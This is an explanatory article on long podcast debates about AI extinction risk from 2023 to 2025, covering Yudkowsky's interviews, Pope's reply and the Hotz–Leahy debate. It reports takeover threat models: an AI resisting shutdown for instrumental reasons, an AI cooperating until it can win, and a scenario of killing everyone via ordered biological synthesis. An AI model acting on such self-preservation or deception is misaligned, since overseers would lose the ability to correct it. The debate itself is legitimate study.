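# Long podcast and livestream debates on AI extinction risk between doom proponents and technologist skeptics, 2023–2025

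## Who debated whom, and what ideas did they take for granted?

Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of people debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would kill everyone, on podcasts and livestreams that ran from ninety minutes to more than four hours. Doom proponents argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Skeptics rejected that conclusion or the policies that proponents drew from it. The best-known skeptics were a hacker who builds AI computers, a founder of a movement for faster technological progress, and a physicist who runs a software company. Several of them expected AI to become very powerful.

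Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the argument that AI could cause human extinction, had been making versions of it for about two decades before these podcasts. The audience changed after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) that analysts at the bank UBS, relying on a firm that estimates web traffic, put its monthly users at 100 million by January. In *19th February 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) trusted a lower number, more than 30 million users, which came from two people with knowledge of the figures. On either count, a podcast host could now open with a product that many listeners had tried.

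Within weeks, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute counts 31,810 signatures. At the end of March Yudkowsky went further in *Time* and called for a moratorium on new large training runs. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

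Signing either text did not make someone a doom proponent. The March letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and the May sentence gives no probability of extinction and does not call for a pause. But the signatures of people building the technology made it harder for hosts to treat extinction as a fringe subject.

### The main recordings

Yudkowsky gave long interviews from February to July 2023. In an early one, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the cryptocurrency show's hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, dropped their agenda partway through because nothing else on it seemed to matter after his main claim. Adams told listeners that he did not know enough to disagree fully with anything he had heard. Fridman (2023) interviewed Yudkowsky for more than three hours in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's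 *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours offering his own reasons why AI might spare humanity.

The Bankless hosts also sought a reply. On 17 April they released *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), a 102-minute interview with Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

Two shows hosted most of the direct debates. Patel's show carried the livestream *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe, ran some smaller exchanges in 2023, such as one between the proponent Connor Leahy and Joseph Jacks, an investor in open-source software companies. Its longer debates include *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) and *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Another proponent,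 Liron Shapira, started his own podcast, Doom Debates, in the middle of 2024, according to his *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026).

| Date | Speakers | Host | Length | Moderator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2023 | Yudkowsky | Bankless | 1 h 38 min | Two hosts ask questions and seldom contest the answers |
| 30 March 2023 | Yudkowsky | Fridman | 3 h 22 min | Interviewer |
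| 6 April 2023 | Yudkowsky | Dwarkesh Podcast | 4 h 3 min | Interviewer who argues against doom |
| August 2023 | Hotz and Leahy | MLST | about 90 min | Scarfe allots ten-minute openings, then steps back |
| 15 August 2023 | Hotz and Yudkowsky | Dwarkesh Podcast | about 90 min | Patel mostly stays out of the way |
| 3 February 2024 | Leahy and "Beff Jezos" | MLST | 3 h | Open conversation, no timed turns in the chapter list |
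| 11 November 2024 | Wolfram and Yudkowsky | MLST | 4 h 19 min | Open conversation, no timed turns in the chapter list |
| from mid-2024 | Shapira and guests | Shapira (Doom Debates) | varies; one or two episodes a week | Host argues the proponent's side |

All of this is a long way from the staged debate, which has a set motion, a clock and usually an audience vote.

### The speakers

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where much of the argument for AI doom developed. He coined the term "friendly artificial intelligence" and wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction.

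Leahy came to the subject by building the kind of AI he now warns about. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which released some of the earliest large open-source language models. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company he led until 2026.

Shapira studied computer science and founded small software startups, including a relationship-coaching service. Before he had a show, he argued with accelerationists in live audio rooms on Twitter, led chants at protests for a pause in AI development, and debated George Hotz a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did.

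Hotz became known in 2007, when at seventeen he was the first person reported to have removed the carrier lock from an iPhone. Sony later sued him over his work on the PlayStation 3. He has since founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, and tiny corp, which makes computers and software for machine learning.

"Beff Jezos" is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who contributed to Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers and co-founded the computing company Extropic. Under the pseudonym, he helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible.

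Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training, created the mathematical software Mathematica and the answer engine Wolfram|Alpha. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he set out computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes nobody can find the outcome faster than by running every step.

### The argument for doom, step by step

In these recordings, the speakers went through much of their reasoning quickly because they expected each other to know it, so a newcomer needs the full argument spelled out. In his opening against Leahy, for example, Hotz treated the idea that intelligence brings power as basic LessWrong material.

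1. Companies will build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Chess programs already hold that position on one narrow board: a grandmaster who replaces the program's move with another will usually do worse.

2. The last stretch may be short, because of recursive self-improvement: AI improves the design of AI, and each generation is better at making the next. For example, a model writes a better training program, and the model that comes out of it writes a better one still. The extreme case is foom, a very fast rise to superintelligence over days or months. A laboratory might have a system about as good as its own engineers in March and one that none of them can follow by May.

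3. Being intelligent does not settle what a mind wants. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The stock example is a brilliant planner that cares only about making paperclips.

4. Nobody yet knows how to choose the goal reliably. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. Suppose that developers reward a chatbot whenever users approve of its answers: they want honesty and may get flattery.

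5. Whatever the final goal, some intermediate aims help. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own survival. A robot that has to deliver a parcel cannot do so after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it any wish to live.

6. Humans then compete with something that plans better than they do and has a use for what they need. They lose, and because the first serious failure is fatal, nobody gets to learn from it and try again.

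Participants sum up their views as P(doom), the probability they give to human extinction from AI or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira puts his at about 50 percent within roughly twenty years, but says anything from 10 to 90 percent would do. That range is too wide for the number to be a measurement. He uses it to declare that the danger is large enough to act on, and asks guests why theirs is lower.

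The number also hides what a speaker is assuming. For the route in the list above, it breaks into three factors:

P(doom) = P(S) × P(M given S) × P(L given S and M)

Here S means that someone builds a superintelligence, M that its goals conflict with human survival, and L that humans lose the contest. If the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the product is about 0.58. If each is 0.5, the product is only 0.125, even though giving even odds at every step does not sound optimistic. During Shapira's talk, one content creator gave a figure of 80 percent if people build superintelligence, and a lower one overall because they might stop. Two speakers can therefore agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, but report very different figures because they disagree about whether politics will prevent it from being built. The formula also leaves out misuse, such as a dictator with an obedient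 superintelligence, which Leahy considers a grave danger in its own right.

The argument does not depend on foom. Yudkowsky told Hotz that a large enough gap in ability would be sufficient, however long it took to develop. The orthogonality thesis is necessary, but it is only a claim about what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it, held in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could be true even if there are objective moral facts, because an agent might be superb at getting what it wants and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

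One reader disputed how far that goes in the comments on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, a LessWrong post. Yudkowsky had told Hotz that unknown aliens might have a five percent chance of being nice. The reader answered that a mind able to reach Earth would probably be curious about everything, including morality, and gave visiting aliens at least a 50 percent chance of matching the wisest humans in moral knowledge. This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because the reader's claim is about what is typical. It does challenge step 4, where proponents need reasons to expect a clever mind with bad goals, beyond showing that one is possible. But the reader argues mainly that such a mind would know what is right, which doesn't mean it would care.

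### Where the skeptics part company

The skeptics in these recordings rejected different links in this chain. Some MLST guests rejected the first, arguing that language models cannot solve problems. Hotz dismissed that argument in his opening against Leahy, saying that if the present model can't solve problems, the next one will.

Hotz expects computers to improve smoothly past human ability, and he began his debate with Yudkowsky by granting both the orthogonality thesis and the possibility of recursive self-improvement. He denied foom, the scenario in which a program on a server farm suddenly begins runaway self-improvement and soon afterwards kills everyone. A world with many superintelligences doesn't frighten him. He fears a company or government having one when he has none, so he wants open-source AI, which anyone can copy and run.

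Verdon also dislikes central control but is far more optimistic than Hotz about where technology is going. In his debate with Leahy, he stressed growth and adaptability and warned about over-legislation, according to MLST's notes. He welcomes powerful AI, whereas Hotz thinks it is dangerous and wants to be armed with it.

According to MLST's summary, Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. If they do not, instrumental convergence does not apply, because a system without goals has no use for power. Hanson, the economist on Bankless, disputes step 2. He has argued with Yudkowsky about foom since 2008, and doubts that one system could improve itself so far ahead of all the others that it would have no rivals.

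The proponents also differ among themselves, mainly in how hopeful they are. On Bankless, Yudkowsky expected everyone to die and saw little anyone could do about it, while Shapira gives even odds of doom. Leahy told Hotz that a group of smart people might solve alignment in about ten years, but that the work was not on track and had a deadline. Yudkowsky also thinks the problem can be solved in principle, given fifty years and unlimited retries. Hotz, the skeptic, was more pessimistic about solving alignment than either of them. He doubted that any technical method would make an AI care about people, and he planned to treat one as an equal and hope for the best.

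## What case did Yudkowsky make on podcasts in 2023?

Yudkowsky gave his three long interviews within seven weeks, and the hosts tested different parts of his argument. The Bankless hosts asked what a newcomer would ask. Fridman and Patel spoke to him after OpenAI released GPT-4, which surprised him, and Patel objected for hours. Researchers also challenged him. In March, Quintin Pope, who works on alignment, published a long written reply to the Bankless interview. In July, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson questioned Yudkowsky at a round table.

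### The basic case

Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that ChatGPT itself was not smart enough to be dangerous. He worried about what companies would build with the investment that followed it.

Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to an audience of investors by comparing it to market prices. Someone with no special knowledge cannot predict next week's Microsoft share price better than the market does, because today's price already reflects whatever that person knows. Yudkowsky calls the market "efficient" relative to that person. A chess engine's moves are efficient relative to any human player, and a superintelligence would be efficient relative to all of humanity on every subject.

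He then used chess to answer the doubt that anyone can predict what something much smarter will do. We can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, will beat a weaker opponent without knowing which moves it will play. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, we can predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals without knowing how. He argued that if those goals don't include people, it will have a better use for the atoms in their bodies and farms, and people will survive only if it blunders.

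This works for Stockfish because everyone knows its goal. Nobody knows what goals a future AI will have, so Yudkowsky still has to show that almost any goal would lead to human extinction, and that engineers can't choose the goal. His test case was asking an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. The task requires an AI that can invent new technology, so nobody can make it safe by limiting the AI's intelligence. Yudkowsky thought no one knew how to build a system that would do this safely. His main evidence was an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use condoms to avoid it.

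He also described how everyone might die. In his scenario, an AI emails instructions to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order, and pays someone to mix the results. This produces microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone dies in the same second. Yudkowsky presented this as the minimum an AI could do, since a mind smarter than his would think of something better. But the scenario is a minimum only if it would work, and neither host asked about the chemistry.

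Adams also asked why an AI couldn't ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants, or leave Earth altogether. In the question session printed with the *Full Transcript* of the interview, Yudkowsky agreed that it could, and that it would spare people if it cared about them even slightly. But he thought a little caring was as hard to build as complete caring, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. That comparison assumes that concern for people has to be engineered in full. It is less convincing if training accidentally leaves an AI with partial, distorted concern, a possibility Patel later pressed.

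Adams also suggested building good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make a good one, and that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone before anyone finds out. He argued that governments would find AI harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. He asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a huge pile of laundry detergent, that smaller piles produce gold, and that nobody can calculate how large a pile has to be before it ignites the atmosphere.

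Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people, so there would be no great disaster beforehand to frighten governments into acting. He was vaguer about timing, saying it might take three years or perhaps fifteen, but not fifty unless civilisation suffered some other catastrophe.

He also said that any hope lay in a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the problem. Within six weeks he called in *Time* for a moratorium. He told Patel that friends had persuaded him to try by telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. He still thought governments were unlikely to agree.

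### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, between the Bankless interview and the other two. Yudkowsky told Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to become, and that he was worried about the next model. He told Patel that he had doubted developers could reach general intelligence by "stacking more layers", or making the same kind of neural network larger, but that GPT-4 had taken this method further than he expected. He still thought GPT-5 would probably not end the world, but he would no longer say the same of GPT-6.

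AI was also staying near human ability for longer than Yudkowsky had expected. He thought he had been biased because it was easier to imagine a machine with every ability than one with a strange mix of them.

Patel expected these changes to make Yudkowsky more hopeful, but they made him less so. Yudkowsky said that as the programs became simpler, their contents became harder to understand, and that people knew less about the goals of a language model than about those of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Patel compared this to a witch trial in which every result proves guilt. Yudkowsky said he would have been far more hopeful if AI had looked like a stronger version of the programs of 2001, because people could tell why those programs gave the answers they did. So some evidence could have made him more hopeful, but by 2023 AI had already developed differently.

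Fridman suggested that researchers could learn about alignment from weaker systems first. Yudkowsky doubted that the lessons would carry over, because a system that can fool its makers poses a different problem from one that can't. To illustrate the difference, he asked Fridman to imagine being sealed in a box and connected to the internet of an alien civilisation that thinks far more slowly than he does. Fridman would have time to plan and act before the aliens noticed anything.

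### Pope's reply, and what training on human text does

Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. He had noticed that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments, so he went through the Bankless interview claim by claim.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky had hoped that language models were close to their limit and feared that investment would lead to something that worked better. Pope thought that present methods could lead to general AI. Engineers designed the transformer, the network behind ChatGPT, for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, play games and process sound. Yudkowsky had said that evolution fitted the human mind to particular tasks, so something more general could outclass us. Pope answered that evolution gave humans a general learning process with a few biases. Learning systems differ mostly in their size and the data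 they learn from.

This matters for safety because it suggests that today's alignment methods will keep working. Pope gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If somebody finds a better network design, developers can probably apply RLHF to it too, perhaps with adjustments that Pope considered ordinary engineering.

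Pope also thought that an AI could learn human values. Yudkowsky had described an enormous space of possible minds, with all of humanity in one small corner. Pope replied that real systems tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possibilities, and that models trained on human writing should end up fairly near us. He considered the strawberry a misleading test because no person has a goal that narrow. People pursue many general goals at once, and the training data contain vast numbers of examples of this.

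Patel similarly argued in his interview that a model has to reproduce the thoughts and feelings behind human text to produce it. Yudkowsky asked whether an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer becomes Buffy. He said a language model learns to predict everyone on the internet and switches characters as the text changes, which no human does. Patel asked whether human text at least made a good outcome more likely. Yudkowsky said it might make one ten times more likely, but the chance would still be almost zero.

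Neither side had strong evidence about what a model wants, if it wants anything. Pope and Patel could point to models that behaved fairly well, but Yudkowsky could reply that an actor playing a nice person would too. Researchers can still investigate the question by examining models and changing how they train them.

Pope's third main objection was to the comparison with computer security. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had said that a team that doubts security is hard has effectively no chance of building a secure operating system, and that alignment is in the same state. Pope answered that most fields are unlike security, and he thought training an AI was more like raising a child. A security engineer faces an attacker who searches for the one weak point. Users may attack a finished model, but training involves no comparable opponent, and the model does not seek out attacks on its own safeguards.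 Yudkowsky, however, worries that a sufficiently capable model becomes the attacker. The security comparison is apt if that happens, so it isn't evidence that it will.

Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about what would follow if Yudkowsky were wrong. Yudkowsky told Bankless that a first-time rocket builder is bound to make mistakes, but would be astonished if a mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought this was backwards, because Yudkowsky was predicting that alignment is extremely hard, and if that prediction is wrong, alignment is easier than he thinks. Pope added that neural networks had worked better than Yudkowsky and many veterans of the field expected. Pope's logic seems right, because an error in a forecast of failure can go either way, whereas an error in a rocket's design usually hurts the rocket.

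Yudkowsky replied briefly, saying that the post was long, asking Pope for its strongest point, and wondering why Pope had answered a simplified podcast version when more detailed arguments existed in writing. Pope chose the passage on self-improvement. Yudkowsky had told Bankless that current AI does not get smarter as it runs, and Pope had objected that developers could easily make ChatGPT do so by training it on its conversations. Yudkowsky said that Pope had misunderstood him, since he meant only that using a finished model does not improve it, and he did not pursue the point further.

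The transcript supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point, because he had said that ChatGPT "doesn't get smarter every time you run it". He had also asked for the strongest argument, and Pope had picked that one. But Pope had said he was more interested in a reply about evolution, and Yudkowsky's comment did not address that or the objections about generality, human values and security. The complaint about the podcast is only partly fair. Yudkowsky had written at length elsewhere, but most Bankless listeners had heard only the podcast version, and Pope was answering that.

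### Could AI do the alignment work?

Patel hoped that AI systems about as capable as humans would help align their successors. In most fields, checking an answer is easier than producing one, so people could let the AI propose a method and then check it.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception. In his scenario, an AI offers a method and correctly predicts how the next system will behave while that system is still too weak to hurt anyone. Then the system grows strong enough for its safety to depend on the method, and the first failure kills everyone. He added that the field had spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic alignment researcher, was right. He doubted that people who couldn't judge between two honest humans could judge an alien mind that might be lying. Patel then suggested asking for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky answered that anyone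 who could state the right theorem would already have done nearly all the work.

Patel also suggested that because a language model produces one word at a time, it has to do much of its thinking in the open, where people can see it scheming. Yudkowsky ridiculed this at first. He said a model that predicts the words of people who plan must be able to plan somewhere inside its network, whether or not it writes the plan down. But he also mentioned that his own institute had funded a project to get models to think out loud, because it offered a little hope. They disagreed about how much of a model's thinking appears in its text, which experiments can measure.

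### Reasoning without precedents

About two and a half hours in, Patel listed his reasons for still thinking doom unlikely, and he and Yudkowsky argued over them for more than an hour. The debate was now less about neural networks and more about how people should form beliefs about an event that has never happened.

Patel distrusted arguments from first principles that end in wild conclusions. He gave the example of a theologian who argues that history has been strange, so the rapture would be no stranger. Yudkowsky replied that, unlike his scenario, the rapture breaks the laws of physics. He then asked whether Patel expected the far future to belong to things that copy themselves or to intelligent things that design other intelligent things. Patel chose the second. Yudkowsky said Patel therefore already believed in a change as vast as the one he was calling too wild to accept. Patel conceded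 that this was a really good point but said it left open how and when the change would happen. That leaves a lot open, because a world of designed minds could still include people.

Next Patel suggested that alignment might be easy once enough talented people worked on it. Yudkowsky surprised him by describing how it could go right. Developers would find people who are kind and argue validly, train a model on their writing, and use it to help keep its successors kind. Patel found this compelling and asked why it didn't deserve even a 1 percent chance. Yudkowsky said he had imagined much the same thing in 2003, and that the people now running AI projects would not try it. He also doubted that money would help, since he knew people with a billion dollars and had no idea how to turn it into good alignment research.

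Yudkowsky answered similarly when Patel raised the idea of using a narrow AI to make humans smart enough to solve alignment. He put the technical chance of success above 10 percent if humanity looked in just the right direction. He did not expect humanity to do that, so a good part of his pessimism was about institutions.

Patel also asked whether progress might slow near the human level because models learn from human text. Yudkowsky replied that some web pages list scrambled codes next to the strings that produced them. Working out the string from the code is far beyond any person, so a model can keep improving at predicting text long after it has passed human ability. Patel agreed. The example shows that the training task doesn't limit models to human ability, although it doesn't show that developers have enough data or computing power to go much beyond it.

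Patel did less well in the exchange about motives. He thought an AI trained on human writing might be sympathetic to people, and Yudkowsky told him to name a goal that would leave humanity flourishing. Patel suggested a zoo, then took it back. He then argued that spruce trees still exist even though humans have run the planet for a long time. Yudkowsky replied that if spruces survive, it will be because some people happen to like them, and that an AI that wanted to preserve old-fashioned life might be just as satisfied with bacteria. He said Patel was imagining reasons for an AI to give him what he wanted, and the AI would not be looking for such reasons. Patel admitted that this was the better argument. But failing to specify a safe goal in conversation is weak evidence about which goals training produces, since nobody could write down the goals of an ordinary kind person either.

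Patel made his best objection near the end, when he said that Yudkowsky was predicting the most extreme event in history but seemed to predict nothing before it. He compared Yudkowsky to an economist who forecasts the collapse of civilisation within ten years but can't say what will happen to the economy in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that endpoints are often easier to predict than the paths to them. He gave the example of natural selection, which explains animals very well after the fact, though nobody could have used it to predict their organs in advance. He also claimed one success, saying that in 2001 he had begun work on a problem he expected to become an emergency, and that it had become one.

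The main dispute was over how to turn uncertainty about AI into a probability. Yudkowsky thinks that people who give humanity even odds of survival are making the same mistake as a lottery player who puts the chance of winning at 50 percent because there are two outcomes, when spreading the uncertainty over a million tickets would give one in a million. In his view, they should spread their uncertainty over all the things an AI might want, very few of which leave people alive.

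Patel reasonably rejected the lottery analogy. We know how a lottery draws its numbers, whereas training doesn't draw a goal at random from every possible goal. Yudkowsky accepted this and said the right starting point would be the records of aliens who had watched ten thousand planets train their AIs, which nobody has. The argument about probability therefore depends on how strongly training narrows the range of goals, which is what Pope and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In his description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Patel directs listeners to this part of the conversation for the main reasons he still thinks doom is unlikely.

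### One try or many?

The round table was *Will AI Destroy Us?*, a 91-minute episode that the writer Coleman Hughes released on 28 July 2023. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of claims about AI. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI. All three guests took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Aaronson, who published a transcript, was pleased that each guest was sometimes outnumbered by the other two.

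Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty that would put AI training chips in licensed, monitored data centres and ban training any model more powerful than GPT-4. If a country such as North Korea stole chips and built its own data centre, the other countries would have to be ready to destroy the facility with conventional weapons.

Aaronson was not ready to go that far. He feared causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another, although he could imagine a threat so close that he would change his mind. He declined to predict what AI would want in twenty years. He was encouraged that AI safety had become an experimental subject. Scientists usually break a hopeless problem into smaller ones until they find one they can solve. He thought work on the harms of present models might help with later dangers, though he granted that there might not be enough time.

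Marcus expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, in ten years or possibly a thousand. He thought extinction unlikely, because some people would be out of reach in Antarctica and others would resist any given disease. He worried more about lesser catastrophes, in which people give machines access to files, code and the internet before anyone can make them do what we intend. He opposed bombing data centres but wanted governments to start drafting treaties now. He had been alarmed when Microsoft left its chatbot Sydney online after it behaved strangely.

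Marcus and Aaronson also disagreed about GPT-4. Marcus said that its training data had included the rules of chess and many games, but it still made illegal moves. Aaronson was impressed that one training method had produced code, poetry and school mathematics without anyone aiming for each separately. Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a teenager, but that people would need longer and longer debates to establish this about each new model.

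In the sharpest exchange on Conversations with Coleman, Marcus disputed the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. He argued that even a single evil genius, far smarter than everyone else, might not accomplish much, and he saw no reason why a clever machine would set out to kill people. Yudkowsky answered that training for ability tends to produce goals, because wanting things is an effective way of getting them. In his view, the machine could be dangerous without malice if it wanted something else.

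Hughes doubted that AI would go suddenly from harmless to lethal. He thought an AI slightly smarter than humans might kill five people, and that we would respond before a worse one arrived. Yudkowsky said that by this logic you could hand someone a billion dollars after checking that they didn't steal five dollars. Hughes instead compared the situation to banks, which suffer a $10,000 fraud, improve their defences, and so prevent a billion-dollar one. Yudkowsky replied that an AI smart enough to understand its position would cooperate until it could win.

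If so, good behaviour from a very capable AI would not be reassuring. But models are unlikely to become perfect at deception all at once, so some should try to hide their aims before they can do it well. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might give itself away if it was stupid enough. How useful that warning would be depends on how much time developers have between the first clumsy attempt and the first successful one.

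## Would wide access to powerful AI keep people safe? George Hotz against Connor Leahy

On Bankless, Adams had suggested building good AIs to fight the bad ones. George Hotz defended a version of that idea against Connor Leahy on MLST in August 2023, arguing that the AIs didn't need to be good as long as there were a lot of them and everyone could have one.

Tim Scarfe, the host, billed the debate as a boxing match and introduced Leahy as the man who says humanity is in desperate trouble. Hotz had the first ten minutes and began by agreeing with Leahy, who joked that it had been a short fight.

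Both men also expected computers to surpass human ability. Hotz pointed out that a person from 1980 looks much like a person from 2020, while an Apple II looks nothing like a modern MacBook. Both thought that intelligence brings power, and both expected AI to flood people with manipulation and spam before it did anything worse. They disagreed about who should hold the new power and whether any human could hold it.

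### Hotz's case for giving everyone AI

Hotz argued that politics can speed up or slow down the growth of intelligence, but that only a catastrophe such as nuclear war would reverse it. He thought people could still influence who gets that intelligence. He described a farm where one "chicken man" rules many chickens because he is smarter than they are, just as farmers rule cows much larger than themselves. Hotz meant the chicken man to represent a company or government, though Leahy later cast AI in that role. Hotz said that if only trusted people could use the best models and chips, he would be one of the chickens.

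Hotz had told Lex Fridman much the same shortly before, saying that the danger came from other humans using AI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He argued that countries rarely gain anything by using nuclear weapons, because conquerors want to dominate people, not rule over irradiated rubble. AI would be much better for domination, so somebody would use it. He expected this to destroy society but not the species, because robots can't reproduce without a chip factory and some people would survive to rebuild.

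Hotz wanted to defend himself with an AI that ran on a computer in his own room and worked for him. Targeted spam already reached him despite Google's filter, and he didn't expect Google or OpenAI to take his side against it. So he wanted developers to release their AI as open source.

Hotz was open to some regulation. Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the computing power developers may use for AI. Hotz thought Leahy's number far too low, but he would support a limit on any organisation's share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20 percent. He wanted to prevent a "51 percent attack", a cryptocurrency term for an attack in which someone who controls most of a network's computing power rewrites its recent records.

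Leahy found this sensible but said it assumed everyone had equally good software. He had trained large models himself and knew that the leading developers had tricks the open-source world lacked. Hotz suggested forcing those developers to publish. Leahy also believed that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to do enormous damage if they found the right algorithm, so a limit on shares would not stop them.

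So a lot depended on how much one discovery could change. Hotz could imagine an algorithm ten times better than existing ones, but not a million times better, and he thought companies would need years to put any breakthrough into use. Leahy considered a sudden leap unlikely but couldn't rule it out. He said the human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees don't go to the moon. He added that even a tenfold gain might lead to further gains. If it produced a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, its owner could run a thousand copies and have them look for the next improvement.

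### Whose side is the AI on?

Leahy mainly replied that nobody would have an obedient superintelligence until somebody solved a hard technical problem. Without a solution, he argued, superintelligences would fight or trade with each other and ignore people. In his version of Hotz's farm, the farmer keeps chickens only for their meat and loses interest in them when he finds a better source of food. He noted that horses had not done well after people stopped needing them for transport.

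Hotz thought that if he owned the computer and ran the software, the AI would be aligned with him. Leahy challenged him to take Llama 65B, an open language model from Meta, and use hypothetical funding to make a version that nobody could "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't, but he thought this tested whether others could exploit an AI, not whether it was aligned with him. For example, an AI playing chess for him might lose even though it was aligned with him.

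Leahy thought this was a good distinction. But Hotz went on to say that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. If so, the AI in his room is useful only against opponents no smarter than it is, and the companies and governments he fears can afford smarter ones.

Hotz then argued that most AIs, like most people, would be inconsistent, and that thousands of them would pull society in different directions. If liberals decided to turn everyone into paperclips, he joked, conservatives would come out strongly against it. Leahy replied that the AIs could all be doing different things, none of which included humans. This is a serious gap in Hotz's argument even if the AIs never cooperate (a question he debated with Yudkowsky the same month), because rival AIs could stop each other from taking everything and still leave nothing for humans.

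### Somalia, and a bomb made in the kitchen

Leahy also thought that Hotz underestimated how well people cooperate. He called coordination a technology that people can improve, just as they improve machines. Male chimpanzees from rival bands attack each other when they meet, but Leahy had recently watched a video of a politician screaming in another's face in parliament without anyone throwing a punch.

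Hotz attributed this to fear. He said he would have a chance against another chimpanzee but none against the FBI. He wanted people to be able to produce their own food, water and electricity, so that it would take a large group to overpower any one person.

Leahy asked whether the typical person was less afraid in America or Somalia, and Hotz said America. Leahy replied that Somalia had no government to tyrannise anyone, though it had in fact had a weak federal government since 2012. Hotz accepted the comparison and said, "In Somalia, you have a chance." He would rather worry about a neighbour with a rocket launcher than live under a tyranny.

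Hotz explained why he hadn't moved there by comparing himself to a tiger in a zoo, which gives up its nature for chopped meat because hunting is hard, and admitted that he was too weak to refuse the meat. He also thought America was a better place to get a powerful AI, which he would ask for a spaceship so that he could leave Earth at close to the speed of light. Leahy asked whether it would be all right if the tigers decided to build the zoo together. Hotz said it would, but that zoos don't come about that way, and Leahy conceded the point.

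Hotz admits that people are less afraid in a country where the state is far stronger than any of them. This counts against his assumption that being weaker than an institution is always the greater danger, though he can still reasonably fear a government more powerful than the one he lives under.

Leahy next supposed that the two of them had discovered a powerful algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because otherwise the government would seize it. He agreed that some people who want to kill everyone would get it too, but said that terrorists also use the encrypted messaging app Signal and it is still a great benefit to the world.

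Leahy thought this reduced the question to whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Hotz had said in his opening that cryptography favours the defender, nuclear bombs favour the attacker, and nobody knows which side AI favours. Leahy asked him to imagine a device that could destroy the universe and that anyone could make in a kitchen with pliers and duct tape. Hotz answered that everyone in such a world would die whatever they did. He said that preventing it would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny", and that he would rather die.

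Leahy asked if the two of them could agree not to destroy the planet. Hotz agreed, and did so again when Leahy included Scarfe, but he thought such agreements work only in groups small enough for everyone to know each other. Leahy believed he could persuade far more people, each of whom would give up only the freedom to build a doomsday device. Hotz objected that AI, unlike the device, could do enormous good. Leahy replied that an AI able to invent anything could also invent the device. Hotz accepted that humanity would eventually find a doomsday weapon, and sooner with AI, but he still expected a pause to turn out worse than open release.

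The easier an agreement is to break in secret, the more tyranny it takes to enforce. Hotz is right about pliers and duct tape, because enforcement would mean watching every kitchen. If dangerous AI requires thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres and leave everyone else alone. But Leahy also feared an algorithm that could run on a phone, and stopping people from using it would take the kind of surveillance Hotz dreads.

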